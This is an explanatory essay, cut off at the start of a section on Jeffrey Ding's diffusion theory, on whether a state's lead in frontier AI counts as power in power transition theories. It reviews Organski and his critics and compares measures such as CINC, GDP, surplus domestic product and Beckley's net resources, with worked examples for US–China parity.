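# Whether a frontier AI lead counts as power in power transition theories

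## What do power transition theories predict?

Power transition theory is an international relations theory about when great powers fight each other. A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, published it in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that major war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order catches up with or overtakes the most powerful state. Several related theories also tie war to the rise and decline of leading states, but they disagree about what power consists of, who attacks and when.

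Power transition theories were developed to explain relations between states whose relative power changed over decades, as populations grew, factories spread and governments learned to tax. Artificial intelligence fits these theories awkwardly because one country's lead in the most capable AI systems can open or close within months. It is unclear whether such a lead counts as power in the sense the theories use. If it does, it could change the odds of war between the United States and China, the two states to which scholars now most want to apply these theories.

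### Organski's argument

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid, while many of his contemporaries saw it as a contest among rival states that kept one another in check. The most powerful state, called the dominant state, sits at the top, with a few great powers below it. *Power Transitions* (Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, 2000) adds a tier of middle powers that matter mainly in their own regions. Great powers have less influence than the dominant state and benefit less from the international order, the body of rules, alliances and trading arrangements under which states deal with each other.

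In power transition theory, a country's power comes from inside it. Organski and Kugler (1980), in *The War Ledger*, contrast this with the older balance-of-power model, in which a state's own resources hardly change and it gains strength mainly by acquiring allies or winning them away from its enemies. Organski and Kugler argue that a large population gives a country a large potential for power, which it realises as its economy becomes more productive and its government gets better at mobilising people and money for national purposes, an ability that later writers call political capacity.

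Countries go through this development at different times. In 1980, Organski and Kugler placed India and Indonesia near the start, China and Brazil partway through, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan among the countries at or near maturity. A populous country that industrialises late can therefore gain on the dominant state for decades without conquering anyone or signing a treaty. In 1958, Organski used this reasoning to correctly predict China's rise. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that he was far more guarded about whether it would end in a war with the United States.

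The risk of war depends on whether a rising state is satisfied with the international order, as well as on its growth. The dominant state is satisfied because it built the order to suit itself, and its allies are satisfied because they share the benefits. The risk comes from states that grew strong after others had divided those benefits. Such a state expects to keep growing, but finds that the dominant state and its allies will concede only a little. Organski calls it a challenger once it approaches the dominant state in power. A state that is satisfied with its place has little reason to fight even when it becomes that powerful.

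Power transition theories predict that war becomes likely when a challenger dissatisfied with the status quo reaches parity, a rough equality of power, with the dominant state. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, describe parity as the opportunity for war and dissatisfaction as the willingness. A much weaker challenger would lose a war, so it puts up with the order it dislikes. Near parity, it has a fair chance of winning, and the dominant state can no longer simply intimidate it. Preponderance, the clear superiority of one state, should therefore keep the peace. The balance-of-power model predicts the opposite, that equality keeps the peace and a state that pulls well ahead will use its strength against the others.

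By convention, parity begins when the challenger has 80 percent of the dominant state's power and ends when it has 120 percent. To cross that band, the challenger's power must grow by half relative to the dominant state's. If power rises in proportion to output, and the challenger's economy grows at 5 percent a year while the dominant state's grows at 2 percent, the crossing takes ln(1.5) / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 14 years. If the challenger grows at 3 percent instead, it takes about 42 years. The dangerous period in Organski's theory therefore normally lasts decades, much longer than an AI lead that lasts months.

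### The test in *The War Ledger*

Organski's 1958 argument rested on a few examples. Two decades later, he and Jacek Kugler tested it against the balance-of-power model and against collective security, the idea that all peaceful states should combine against any aggressor. They limited the test to the largest wars, those in which major powers fought all out and stood to lose territory or population. Four wars qualified, according to the archived dataset, *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974*: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars.

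In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product. They paired off the strongest states, which they called contenders, and followed each pair through periods of roughly twenty years. For each period they recorded whether the two states were about equal, whether one was overtaking the other and whether they fought. Ten of the twenty observations for the contenders involved an overtaking, and five of those ended in war. None of the other ten ended in war, although the two states were roughly equal in six of them.

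In this table, equal pairs stayed at peace as long as neither was overtaking the other, which counts against the idea that equality is dangerous in itself. The table also suggests that overtaking is close to a necessary condition for a major war, but far from a sufficient one. However, the sample is small. The five observations of war come from at most four wars, so they are not all independent, and moving one or two cases to another cell would change the pattern a lot.

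In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler also found that the losers of major wars made up their economic losses in less than two decades, a pattern they called the phoenix factor. Winners and losers alike ended up about where they would have been without the war. If even defeat in a world war has so little effect on relative power after twenty years, then relative power in the long run depends on whatever sets a country's underlying rate of growth, and any temporary advantage is subject to the same pull back to trend.

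### The case against the evidence

Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, has criticised power transition theory in two books. *China, the U.S., and the Power-Transition Theory* (Chan, 2008) uses past transitions, both peaceful and violent, to question whether an overtaking is the moment of greatest danger. *Thucydides's Trap?* (Chan, 2020) also criticises Graham Allison, who popularised a simpler version of the idea under that name. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) brought Chan together with six reviewers of the second book, two of whom work within the power transition tradition.

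Chan objects that France, Prussia, Russia and Japan were not fighting over Britain's place at the top of the world order, so the two earlier wars of the four seem to test something else. Jack Levy of Rutgers University, one of the reviewers, agrees. He also largely accepts Chan's reading of the world wars, which is that Germany chiefly wanted to dominate the European continent and in 1914 worried most about the rise of Russia. On that reading, none of the four wars is a clear case of a challenger taking on the dominant state, which is a serious problem for a test that includes only four wars.

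Power transition scholars have long known that they have few cases to study, so they looked for the same pattern within regions. Douglas Lemke proposed that each region has its own hierarchy, with a local dominant state and local challengers, which yields many more pairs of states to study. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) used the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard to judge whether the research programme's successive revisions led to new testable predictions or merely explained away old failures. They counted Lemke's extension as progress and thought the programme healthy on the whole, but they saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when these wars begin, who begins them and by what mechanism.

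Douglas Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) has since cast doubt on the wider evidence too. Gibler found that neighbouring states' relative capabilities barely change over time, so whether two neighbours are at parity mostly reflects the conditions under which they became states. Once he controlled for those conditions, the statistical link between parity and militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no relation between parity and war either. J. Patrick Rhamey, defending the theory three years later in DiCicco and colleagues, still called the link between parity and war consistently confirmed, which is too strong given Gibler's result. But neighbours whose relative power hardly changes are a poor test of a theory about overtaking, so Gibler's result mainly weakens the claim that parity itself is dangerous.

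Lebow and Valentino (2009) make the broadest criticism of power transition theories in *Lost in transition*. They find that no state has ever ordered the international system to its own liking for long at the expense of the other major powers. By their count, transitions are rare and most have been peaceful. Differences in economic growth seldom produced transitions, which have more often resulted from wars than caused them. In Lebow's dataset of wars since 1648, presented in *The Past and Future of War*, rising and dominant powers fought mostly over standing and seldom over security or material interest.

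Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Organski's dominant state must be the strongest and have shaped the international order in its favour, but it need not be able to dictate to every other state. The claim about growth is harder to dismiss. If wars redistribute power more than economic growth does, then growth matters less to power transitions than Organski supposed, which weakens any argument that a technology will cause a transition by speeding up one economy's growth.

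Organski made dissatisfaction essential to the theory, yet few tests include it because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. They have tried the similarity of states' alliances and the interest rates at which states borrow, among other measures. The United States passed Britain in total output between 1875 and 1880, and the two never fought over it. Chan counts this against the theory. Levy argues that the theory predicts peace in this case, because the United States was broadly content with the British-led order and wanted only a larger share of it. This defence is fair if there is evidence of American contentment besides the absence of war. Rhamey warns against inferring satisfaction from peaceful behaviour, since a state may keep quiet because it is weak. Chan also objects that the theory makes the dominant state satisfied by definition, although he thinks the United States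 has often tried to revise the order it leads.

The theory's defenders reply that critics have attacked a cruder theory than the one they hold. Rhamey stresses that the theory is about probabilities, with parity and dissatisfaction each raising the risk of war and the two together raising it most. Tadeusz Kugler, also in DiCicco and colleagues, says that early researchers never claimed that transitions cause wars, only that war is most likely during them. He and Rhamey both complain that Chan ignores decades of later research, including the work on political capacity. They have a point about the later research, but claims about probabilities are very hard to refute or confirm with only a handful of cases. The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that some of the worst wars came while one great power was overtaking another, though many overtakings happened without a war.

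Whether war is more likely before or after the challenger overtakes the dominant state remains unsettled. Organski thought in 1958 that the challenger would attack before it had caught up. *The War Ledger* found that it attacked afterwards. By 2000 Tammen and colleagues were again reporting that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy finds an early attack odd, since a state that is still weaker but growing fast does better to wait. The declining state, by contrast, may prefer to fight while it can still win. Tammen and colleagues answer that a dominant state would wreck its own order and alarm its allies by starting a preventive war. Levy is not persuaded that these concerns would be a high priority for it.

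### Three other theories of rise and decline

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), defined power as a state's military, economic and technological capabilities, so technology counts directly and not only through its effect on output. He argued that a state tries to change the international system when it expects a net gain, and keeps expanding until it can gain no more. The cost of defending the leading state's position then tends to rise faster than its ability to pay, while rivals grow and copy its methods. Eventually the distribution of power no longer matches the distribution of influence and privilege. Gilpin thought that a great war usually settled the mismatch. Either side could start it, and he regarded preventive war as a tempting choice for a state in decline. He gave no threshold like the 80 percent rule. Levy calls the book theoretically rich but notes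 that it never produced a sustained programme of empirical tests.

George Modelski and William Thompson's long-cycle theory defines power more narrowly, as the ability to act across the oceans, which they measured by each state's share of the world's major naval forces. Pioneering new industries gives a state the economic lead that pays for its fleet. In the theory, a global war roughly once a century leaves one state with a commanding share of naval power. That share then erodes, and rivals build fleets of their own. The challenger tends to be a strong land power that tries to dominate its own region, and a wider war follows as the ocean-going powers combine against it. The danger is greatest late in the cycle, when naval power has spread among several states. Long-cycle theorists therefore care less about two economies drawing level than about the leading state losing its dominance in one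 decisive kind of force.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) reversed Organski's expectation about which state is the aggressor. Copeland argued that the state with the strongest military starts major wars, when its leaders come to believe that it is in deep and unavoidable decline. He distinguished military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning the population, territory and other resources that a state could later turn into strength. The danger is greatest when a state has the best army but an inferior economic base, such as Germany facing Russia before 1914, because its leaders can see that their lead will not last. When there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even if they are about equal, but when there are several, it needs a marked military advantage because it may have to fight all the others. Copeland therefore gives leaders'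 expectations more weight than the current balance of power, an idea also found in bargaining theories of war.

### What would make an AI lead count

A frontier AI lead is the gap between the best AI systems of two states. The AI leader is the state whose developers have the most capable systems, and the AI follower is the state behind it. Analysts express the lead as the number of months the follower would need to match the leader's current systems, or as a difference in points on capability tests. The terms "AI leader" and "AI follower" don't describe overall power, so the AI leader can still be the challenger.

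None of the theorists above include the quality of a country's software in a measure of power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory can accommodate AI anyway. Organski's successors already treat power as the product of demographic, economic and political capacity, and the paper presents AI as a general-purpose technology that affects all three. That is a good reason to bring AI into the theory, but it does not show that a lead in AI adds to power. Both states may have AI that is good enough to transform their economies, even if one state's AI is somewhat better.

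An AI lead has opposite effects depending on whether the dominant state or the challenger holds it. If the dominant state leads in AI and the lead adds to its power, the system moves away from parity. Organski's theory then predicts a lower risk of war, because the challenger is less likely to win. Under the balance-of-power model, the same lead raises the risk. Copeland's theory has mixed implications. A dominant state that expects AI to restore its position has less reason to strike early, but a militarily strong challenger that had expected to overtake it, and now expects to fall behind for good, may develop the fears that Copeland attributed to declining states.

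If the challenger leads in AI, it overtakes the dominant state sooner. Organski thought rapid rises especially dangerous because they leave both sides little time to adjust to each other. But a fast rise also shortens the time spent near parity. In the earlier example, a challenger growing at 8 percent a year instead of 5 would cross the band in about 7 years instead of 14. The theory doesn't specify a growth rate at which the shorter time near parity would offset the greater shock. A faster rise is clearly worse for a declining state of the kind Copeland described.

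A lead has to meet three conditions before these predictions apply. First, it must be broad enough to raise a state's general capability, meaning the output of its whole economy, the reach of its government, or its armed strength across many kinds of fighting. Higher test scores do not do this, and neither do higher profits for a few companies unless the gains spread. Long-cycle theory differs somewhat, since a narrow advantage would count if it decided who controlled the oceans or whatever has taken their place.

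The lead must also add to national power before the follower catches up. Firms, ministries and armies need time to put a new system to use. If they need five years and the follower's developers match the system in one, the follower's firms and ministries can start adopting it just a year after the leader's. Most of the leader's advantage is then gone before it shows up in any measure of national power.

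The remaining condition is that the gain in power has to last after the follower's AI systems have caught up. In the same example, suppose the dominant state's AI lead adds one percentage point to its growth for one year. If it keeps the extra output permanently and the challenger gains nothing from AI that year, the challenger would overtake it about four months later than otherwise. To delay the overtaking by ten years, the dominant state would need the extra point every year for about thirty years, or a much larger boost over a shorter time.

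## How is power measured, and where would AI appear?

Whether one state has overtaken another depends on how researchers measure power, and they disagree about that. Some count soldiers, steel production and population. Others use the size of the economy, sometimes adjusted for poverty or weak government. None of the standard measures includes AI, so a frontier AI lead can affect them only by changing one of the quantities they include.

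### The Composite Index of National Capability

The most widely used measure is probably the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. J. David Singer, an American political scientist, devised it in the 1960s for the Correlates of War Project, which collects data on states and their wars since 1816. It combines six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. According to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), researchers add up each quantity across all states in a given year and work out every state's share of the total. A state's score is the average of its six shares:

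CINC = (total population share + urban population share + steel share + energy share + personnel share + spending share) / 6

In the manual's example, a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores 0.031. A state with all the world's capabilities would score 1.

The project looked for quantities that meant roughly the same thing in every country and every year since 1816, which ruled out most candidates. Energy consumption is a proxy for the size of the manufacturing base a country can support, and iron and steel production is the closest available measure of raw industrial output. The project left out the quality of government because it affects how efficiently a state uses its capabilities but is not itself a capability. The manual also distinguishes material capabilities from power, which it defines as the ability to exercise and resist influence.

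*Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compares CINC with three alternatives and judges it the least effective of the four. Jacek and Tadeusz Kugler, who co-wrote the paper, belong to the power transition school. The paper's main complaint is that CINC overrates states that devote a large part of a modest economy to their armed forces. CINC grossly exaggerated Soviet strength, as the Soviet collapse showed. The paper adds that changing the weights of the six components, or including nuclear weapons as a seventh, makes little difference.

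A state's CINC score can also change for reasons unrelated to its own strength. The score is based on the state's shares of world totals, so when a populous country with little industry becomes independent, every other state's share of world population falls, while shares of world steel production hardly change. The score of a state that owes most of it to population therefore falls more than that of an industrial state.

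### GDP and two corrections to it

Organski preferred a single number, gross national product. National output is the number of people multiplied by what each of them produces, so it combines two of the sources of power in his theory. It also needs no separate count of soldiers or weapons, because a government that faces a threat can shift money from civilian to military uses. Researchers have since switched to gross domestic product (GDP), which covers production within a country's borders. Its usual formula is

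GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

To compare countries, researchers must convert their GDPs into one currency. Market exchange rates show what a country's output would buy abroad. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for differences in local prices, which raises the figures for poorer countries, where many services are cheap. Fisunoglu and colleagues prefer PPP. It suits soldiers' pay and ships built at home, but it is less suited to imports such as advanced computer chips, which countries buy at world prices.

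GDP avoids CINC's error about the Soviet Union, whose economy was never close to the size of the American one. Researchers also have GDP estimates for the past 2,000 years, thanks largely to the economic historian Angus Maddison. But GDP doesn't account for how much of a country's output its people need to survive, or how much its government can collect.

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz addressed the problem of subsistence in *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020). Their measure, Surplus Domestic Product (SDP), deducts $3 per person per day from GDP, in 2011 dollars at PPP:

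SDP = GDP − ($3 × 365 × population)

The measure subtracts an allowance of $1,095 per person per year from GDP, on the reasoning that a government can't spend on weapons the money its people need for food. This removes half the GDP of a country with an average income of $2,190, but less than 2 percent for a country with an average income of $60,000.

Fisunoglu and colleagues doubt that poor societies are so hard to mobilise, since North Vietnam fought very effectively despite being far poorer than South Vietnam. They also find that SDP and GDP rank the great powers similarly and give similar dates for when one overtook another. They report that China does slightly better by SDP than by GDP, which is odd because the deduction for subsistence always takes a larger share of the poorer country's output. The difference presumably comes from the underlying output data. SDP adds little to GDP when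 comparing the United States and China, because few people in either country now live near subsistence.

The other correction multiplies GDP by political capacity. Organski and Kugler had proposed this in 1980, but their index compared each government only with governments of similar economies. It could compare Britain with Germany and was much less reliable for the United States and China. Fisunoglu and colleagues replaced it with what they call absolute political extraction. They first estimate the highest share of GDP that a government could collect in tax, given the country's mining, farming, exports, education, working population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Then they estimate how close the government comes to that limit. Finally, they multiply the result by life expectancy, as a sign of what the government gives back to its people:

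Weighted GDP = GDP × tax collected relative to the feasible maximum × life expectancy

Both corrections range from 0 to 1. The country with the lowest life expectancy gets a 0 for it, so the formula, taken literally, gives that country no power however large its economy, though this matters little for great powers.

Fisunoglu and colleagues consider weighted GDP the most accurate of the four measures because it fits what scholars believe about the past 40 years. It shows a weak Soviet Union, a period with a single superpower and a Chinese challenge after 2000. This is a weak test because scholars' beliefs about who was powerful come partly from the same economic figures. The paper also does not check whether weighted GDP predicts who wins wars or when they break out.

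### Beckley's net resources

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, did test his measure against outcomes. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argued that GDP and CINC add up a country's assets without deducting what it costs to feed, police and protect its people. A big population produces a lot and also consumes a lot. What matters in a contest between states is what remains, which Beckley calls net resources. No statistical office publishes that figure, so he approximates it by

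GDP × GDP per person, or equivalently GDP² / population

GDP is a proxy for the size of a country's resources, and GDP per person is a proxy for how efficiently the country uses them. If two countries have the same GDP, the one with fewer people scores higher.

The best case for Beckley's index is nineteenth-century China. Maddison estimates that in 1870 China's GDP was nearly twice Britain's, but Britain's output per person was about six times China's. The index therefore puts Britain ahead by about three to one. Britain had by then defeated China in two wars, which would be hard to explain if GDP measured power well.

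Beckley also tested the measures on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and net resources predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross measures did. When he substituted his index into recent statistical studies from leading journals, it improved the fit of most of them.

These results support deducting the costs of a large, poor population more than they support this particular formula. GDP and Beckley's index can predict different winners only when the side with the larger economy is also much poorer per person, so only those contests can justify preferring his index to GDP. The results also concern who wins wars, whereas power transition theory is about when wars break out.

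The formula gives odd results outside the great powers. At market exchange rates, it gives Singapore more than four times India's score. North Vietnam outlasted the United States with a tiny fraction of American net resources, which is as much of a problem for Beckley as for SDP. The index works best as a rough guide for comparing large states.

### When did China overtake the United States?

Fisunoglu and colleagues tracked the great powers from 1980 onwards on their four measures. China overtook the United States in 1995 by CINC and around 2015 by GDP at PPP. It was approaching parity around 2019 by weighted GDP, partly because American political capacity had been falling, and fell faster after 2010. It had not overtaken the United States by GDP at market exchange rates. The United States remains well ahead on Beckley's index.

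The theory's predictions depend on how power is measured. In 2007, China's CINC score was 0.199 and the United States' was 0.142, so China was already 40 percent ahead, beyond the upper limit of parity. If CINC were the right measure, the most dangerous years would have passed without a war and with little notice. Fisunoglu and colleagues reasonably conclude that CINC is wrong, since few people would say that China has dominated world politics since the 1990s.

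China's position relative to the United States in 2025 also depends on how its GDP is converted into dollars. The International Monetary Fund estimates American GDP at about $30.6 trillion and Chinese GDP at about $19.4 trillion at market exchange rates, or $41.0 trillion at PPP. China's GDP was thus 63 percent of America's at market rates, still below the parity band, and 134 percent at PPP, already above it. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that war is becoming more or less likely first has to defend their choice of measure.

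The measures differ even more on changes in power than on levels. Across the cases in Fisunoglu and colleagues, GDP and weighted GDP have a correlation of 0.98, so they nearly always agree on which states are large, but the correlation between their changes over time is only 0.59. For CINC and weighted GDP, the correlation is 0.62 for levels and 0.11 for changes. A theory about overtaking depends on which states are gaining, and differences between the measures could easily hide a small gain from AI.

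### What a 10 percent gain would do

Suppose AI raises one state's GDP by 10 percent, while the other state's GDP and both populations stay the same. The first state's score on Beckley's index rises 21 percent, because GDP enters the index twice and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Its SDP rises slightly more than 10 percent, because output grows while the subsistence allowance stays the same.

The table below applies this to the 2025 estimates. Each entry is China's score as a percentage of the American score. SDP is calculated with a subsistence allowance 50% larger than in 2011, as a rough correction for inflation.

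| Measure | 2025 | If the US gains 10% | If China gains 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market exchange rates | 63 | 58 | 70 |
| GDP, PPP | 134 | 122 | 147 |
| SDP, PPP | 129 | 117 | 142 |
| Beckley's index, market exchange rates | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Beckley's index, PPP | 44 | 36 | 53 |

A 10 percent gain is very large for a single technology, but it doesn't change which state is ahead by any of these measures. Whether it widens or narrows the gap depends on the measure. By GDP at market exchange rates, the United States is already ahead, so an American gain moves the two states further from parity. By GDP at PPP, China is ahead, so the same gain brings them closer together. By SDP, it moves them into the parity band. The prediction that an AI lead held by the dominant state reduces the risk of war therefore requires agreement on which state is dominant.

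Beckley's index also shortens the time two states spend near parity, because it counts a difference in growth twice. If both populations stayed constant, the challenger in the earlier example would cross the parity band in about 7 years instead of 14. Starting from its 44 percent at PPP, China would reach the lower edge of the band in about ten years at the same growth rates of 5 and 2 percent.

With GDP weighted by political capacity, the result depends on taxation. A 10 percent rise in GDP raises the index by 10 percent only if the government taxes the new output as heavily as the old. If tax receipts stay the same because the gains go to companies that pay little tax, tax as a share of GDP falls by about 9 percent. As long as the feasible maximum share and life expectancy have not changed, that fall exactly cancels the rise in GDP, and the index does not move. This seems right for a theory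 about what governments can mobilise, and it makes weighted GDP the hardest of the measures for a state to raise through AI.

CINC does not include GDP, so AI could affect it only through its six components. If AI raised American GDP by 10 percent and Washington kept defence spending at the same share of GDP, its military budget would also rise by 10 percent. The US share of world military spending would then grow from roughly 37 percent to a little over 39 percent. Because CINC averages the six components, this would add about 0.004 to the US score. If data centres also raised American energy use by 5 percent, that would add about 0.001. Together, the two changes would raise the US score, currently around 0.14, by about 3 percent.

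Part of that small rise would come from electricity use, whatever the quality of the AI models. A state whose chips needed twice as much electricity for the same work would gain about twice as much in CINC's energy component. Automation in the armed forces could lower a state's score. Military personnel are troops that a national government holds ready for combat against foreign adversaries, according to the definition reproduced in Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026). If autonomous drones let an army do the same job with half the soldiers, the state's share of military personnel would fall, and CINC would show a loss of capability unless spending made up the difference.

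### Resources and unused capability

CINC and GDP measure resources that a state already has or has produced during the year. A frontier AI model is a capability, in that people could do more if they used it. Finishing a model's training does not by itself change the country's farms, factories or armed forces.

GDP includes some of the cost of building a model. Under international accounting rules, spending on software and research counts as investment, and statisticians value the work a company does for itself at what it cost. A model that cost a billion dollars to develop therefore adds about a billion dollars to GDP over the period of development, whether it turns out to be the best in the world or a failure. A country that later matches the model for a tenth of the price gets the same capability but a much smaller addition to its GDP.

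Data centres raise GDP in a similar way. Construction counts as investment as soon as it takes place. Imported chips also count as investment, but GDP subtracts imports, so buying them does not directly raise it. A boom in AI spending can therefore raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive, or even if nobody ever does. Some of AI's early effect on GDP will reflect this spending rather than higher productivity.

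Other uses of AI might strengthen a state without appearing in GDP or CINC, even later. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, divides AI's effects on the balance of power into three areas: deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand a situation and adapt as it changes. The standard measures cover the resources. If AI helped a government read an opponent's intentions better, the state might do better in a crisis, but its GDP and CINC score would stay the same. OpenAI has an interest in presenting AI as important to national power, but the standard measures do have this gap.

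The distinction between resources and capabilities is less sharp than it seems, however. Like a frontier model, a car factory is not a weapon, but Organski counted it towards power because governments can turn civilian industry to war production, as they did on a vast scale in both world wars. Scholars therefore have some idea of how much military strength a given amount of output can produce. There is no comparable record for frontier models, so nobody knows how much power to attribute to a state that has one.

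### Are the indices out of date?

Perhaps an AI lead fails to register only because these measures are out of date. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives good support for this objection. It argues that major innovations change the value of what states already have, as well as adding something new. Railways benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel, and the Industrial Revolution made industrial capacity central to national power. Similarly, CSET suggests, AI that depends on large amounts of data may favour authoritarian states that already keep extensive records on their populations. If so, an index with fixed components and equal weights will become less accurate even if every figure in it is correct.

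The objection is strong against CINC. The Correlates of War Project has considered supplementing or replacing steel with semiconductors and personal computers, but its 2017 manual reports no final decision and notes that each has its own problems. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a component based on chip production would rank it among the great powers. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* still has the same six components.

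The manual defends counting steel production on the grounds that its decline in rich countries mirrors a wider decline in heavy manufacturing, as these countries move into computers and other high technology. This is a poor defence, because a country that makes less steel after moving on to something more advanced may be growing stronger while its CINC score falls.

The project has changed its industrial indicator once, from pig iron to steel, starting with the figures for 1900. It accepted the change because, by 1910, virtually every iron-producing country ranked the same in steel as in iron. That kept the series consistent, but it also meant waiting until the new technology no longer altered the ranking. On the same principle, the project would add AI only once an AI lead had stopped making a difference. There is also a delay in the data, as version 7.0 was published in February 2026 but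 ends in 2022. An AI lead of a few months would be over long before it could appear in CINC, even if AI were one of the index's components.

GDP is much less vulnerable to the objection, because it isn't tied to any particular technology. It includes the value of software now, just as it included the value of steel when steel mattered most. Statisticians miss some of the benefit of free or rapidly improving products, but a technology that greatly raised a country's output would eventually raise its measured GDP. If a large AI lead has no visible effect on GDP after several years, the most likely explanation is that firms have not used it well or that the follower has gained just as much. The main exception is a lead that affects only military strength, which could be large without changing GDP much.

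Adding AI to CINC as a seventh component would assume an answer to the question of whether an AI lead counts as power. Suppose the United States had 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China had 15 percent. If this component were added to the 2007 scores with the same weight as the other six, the American score would rise from 0.142 to 0.222, and China's would fall from 0.199 to 0.192. A Chinese lead of 40 percent would become an American lead of about 15 percent, entirely because of the decision to make AI computing power a seventh of the total.

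A revised index would need to predict something the old ones do not, such as the outcomes of wars or disputes. Beckley could run such a test because he had 200 years of cases with rich and poor states on opposite sides. The existing indices may well be out of date, but no great powers have yet fought a war in which one had a clear lead in frontier AI, so there is no evidence yet from which to estimate the proper weight for AI.

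### Measures of AI itself

Some researchers measure AI strength separately. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measures of what they call national power in agentic AI, meaning AI systems that pursue complex goals on their own. One is the total computing power a country can devote to such systems, measured in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a thousand billion billion calculations per second). They also count the country's frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations so far. Two ratios give the shares of this computing power and of these models that the country controls without relying on foreign suppliers.

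Clancy and Naugle base their model on air power. A small fleet of the latest fighter aircraft can beat a larger fleet from several generations earlier, and a country that cannot build its own aircraft depends on those that can. Because of this comparison, they count recent AI models separately. Air forces learned from combat how large an advantage a newer generation gave them. A count of AI models shows that one state reached a new generation before another, but not how large an advantage that gives it. A six-month lead would appear as a gap in the newest generation that closed when the follower released its own model.

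The paper describes its measures as notional and assumes from the start that agentic AI will become an instrument of national power. It is therefore more useful for describing who is ahead in AI than for deciding whether being ahead adds to overall power. Its model also leaves out improvements in training methods that would let a country do more with the same hardware, so it could underrate a follower with efficient developers and few chips.

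National AI rankings are broader. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from the team behind Stanford University's annual AI Index, compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, which range from research and investment to education, policy and public opinion. A high score indicates an active AI sector but not necessarily the best models, and a country that has the best models could lose points if its public is wary of AI. The tool therefore measures more than a frontier AI lead but less than national power.

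Others combine AI with traditional measures of power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) rates countries on six groups of indicators and takes their unweighted average. One group combines AI investment and the spread of AI within a country, relative to its income, with population, GDP per person and foreign investment. Another covers military spending and military strength. France scores 8.15 out of 10 and the United Kingdom 8.08.

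Most of the inputs are ranks, which makes very different indicators easy to combine but discards the size of any lead. In AI investment, the top country gets 10 points and the runner-up 9.33, whether the top country invests 1 percent more or ten times as much. A country that rose from fifteenth to first place in AI investment would gain about 0.3 points in the overall score if all five indicators in that group were available.

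Broader indices have a related problem with scale. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, combines 131 indicators of resources and influence in its Asia Power Index. In 2025 it gave the United States 80.5 points and China 73.7. The parity band requires a measure on which twice the score means twice the power, and a scale built from many indicators need not have that property. China's score is 92 percent of the American score, but this doesn't show that China has 92 percent of American power and is inside the band. Scores on AI capability tests can have the same problem.

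The choice between totals and averages comes up again in measures of technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2023), a Washington think tank, compared innovation and advanced industry in China and the United States. It found that China had passed the United States in total innovation output but remained behind in proportion to its size. The total resembles Organski's view of power, and the proportional figure is closer to the efficiency that Beckley adds to it.

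A measure designed for power transition theory would also have to track AI adoption, because that is how better models would raise output or improve government. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) lists adoption by institutions among the foundations of AI rivalry, along with semiconductors, computing infrastructure, data centres and industrial coordination. Researchers can count chips and data centres fairly easily, but adoption is much harder to measure, since a ministry may buy access to a model without changing how its staff work.

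## Does power go to the inventor or to the fastest adopter?

There are two main accounts of how a new technology makes one state stronger than another. In the older one, power goes to the state whose firms create and dominate the newest industries, so having the best AI would matter almost at once. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that power goes to the state that spreads a technology most widely through its economy, which takes decades. If he is right, a lead of a few months in building AI models adds little to national power by itself.

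### Leading sectors

Leading-sector theory holds that states rise by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries. According to a review from the IMF (2024), Paul Kennedy and other influential historians popularised the theory. Modelski and Thompson's long-cycle theory relies on a version of it. The usual examples are British cotton textiles in the late eighteenth century, German chemicals in the late nineteenth and Japanese consumer electronics in the 1980s.

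The process starts with a breakthrough that creates a new industry. The country whose firms first turn it into a product gains experience and scale before anyone else enters the market. At first these firms have little competition, so they can charge far more than the product costs to make and export it to countries that cannot make it. They put the profits into research and new factories and equipment. The industry grows much faster than the rest of the economy, and its suppliers grow with it. The government collects more tax, which it can eventually spend on its armed forces. The advantage fades once foreign firms learn to make the same product.

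In leading-sector theory, a frontier AI lead counts once the leader's firms can sell what their rivals cannot, provided the lead lasts long enough for them to collect monopoly profits. British cotton manufacturers dominated world trade for about a century. An AI developer whose foreign rival offers a similar model within months, perhaps for free, has much less time to charge high prices. Even this theory therefore gives little weight to a brief lead, unless the lead rests on something harder to copy, such as the ability to make the most advanced chips.

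### Ding's diffusion theory

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) proposed a different mechanism, which he developed into the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. It applies to general-purpose technologies, which he described to The Wire China as technologies that keep improving, have a wide variety of uses, and have their full effect only when other technologies change alongside them.

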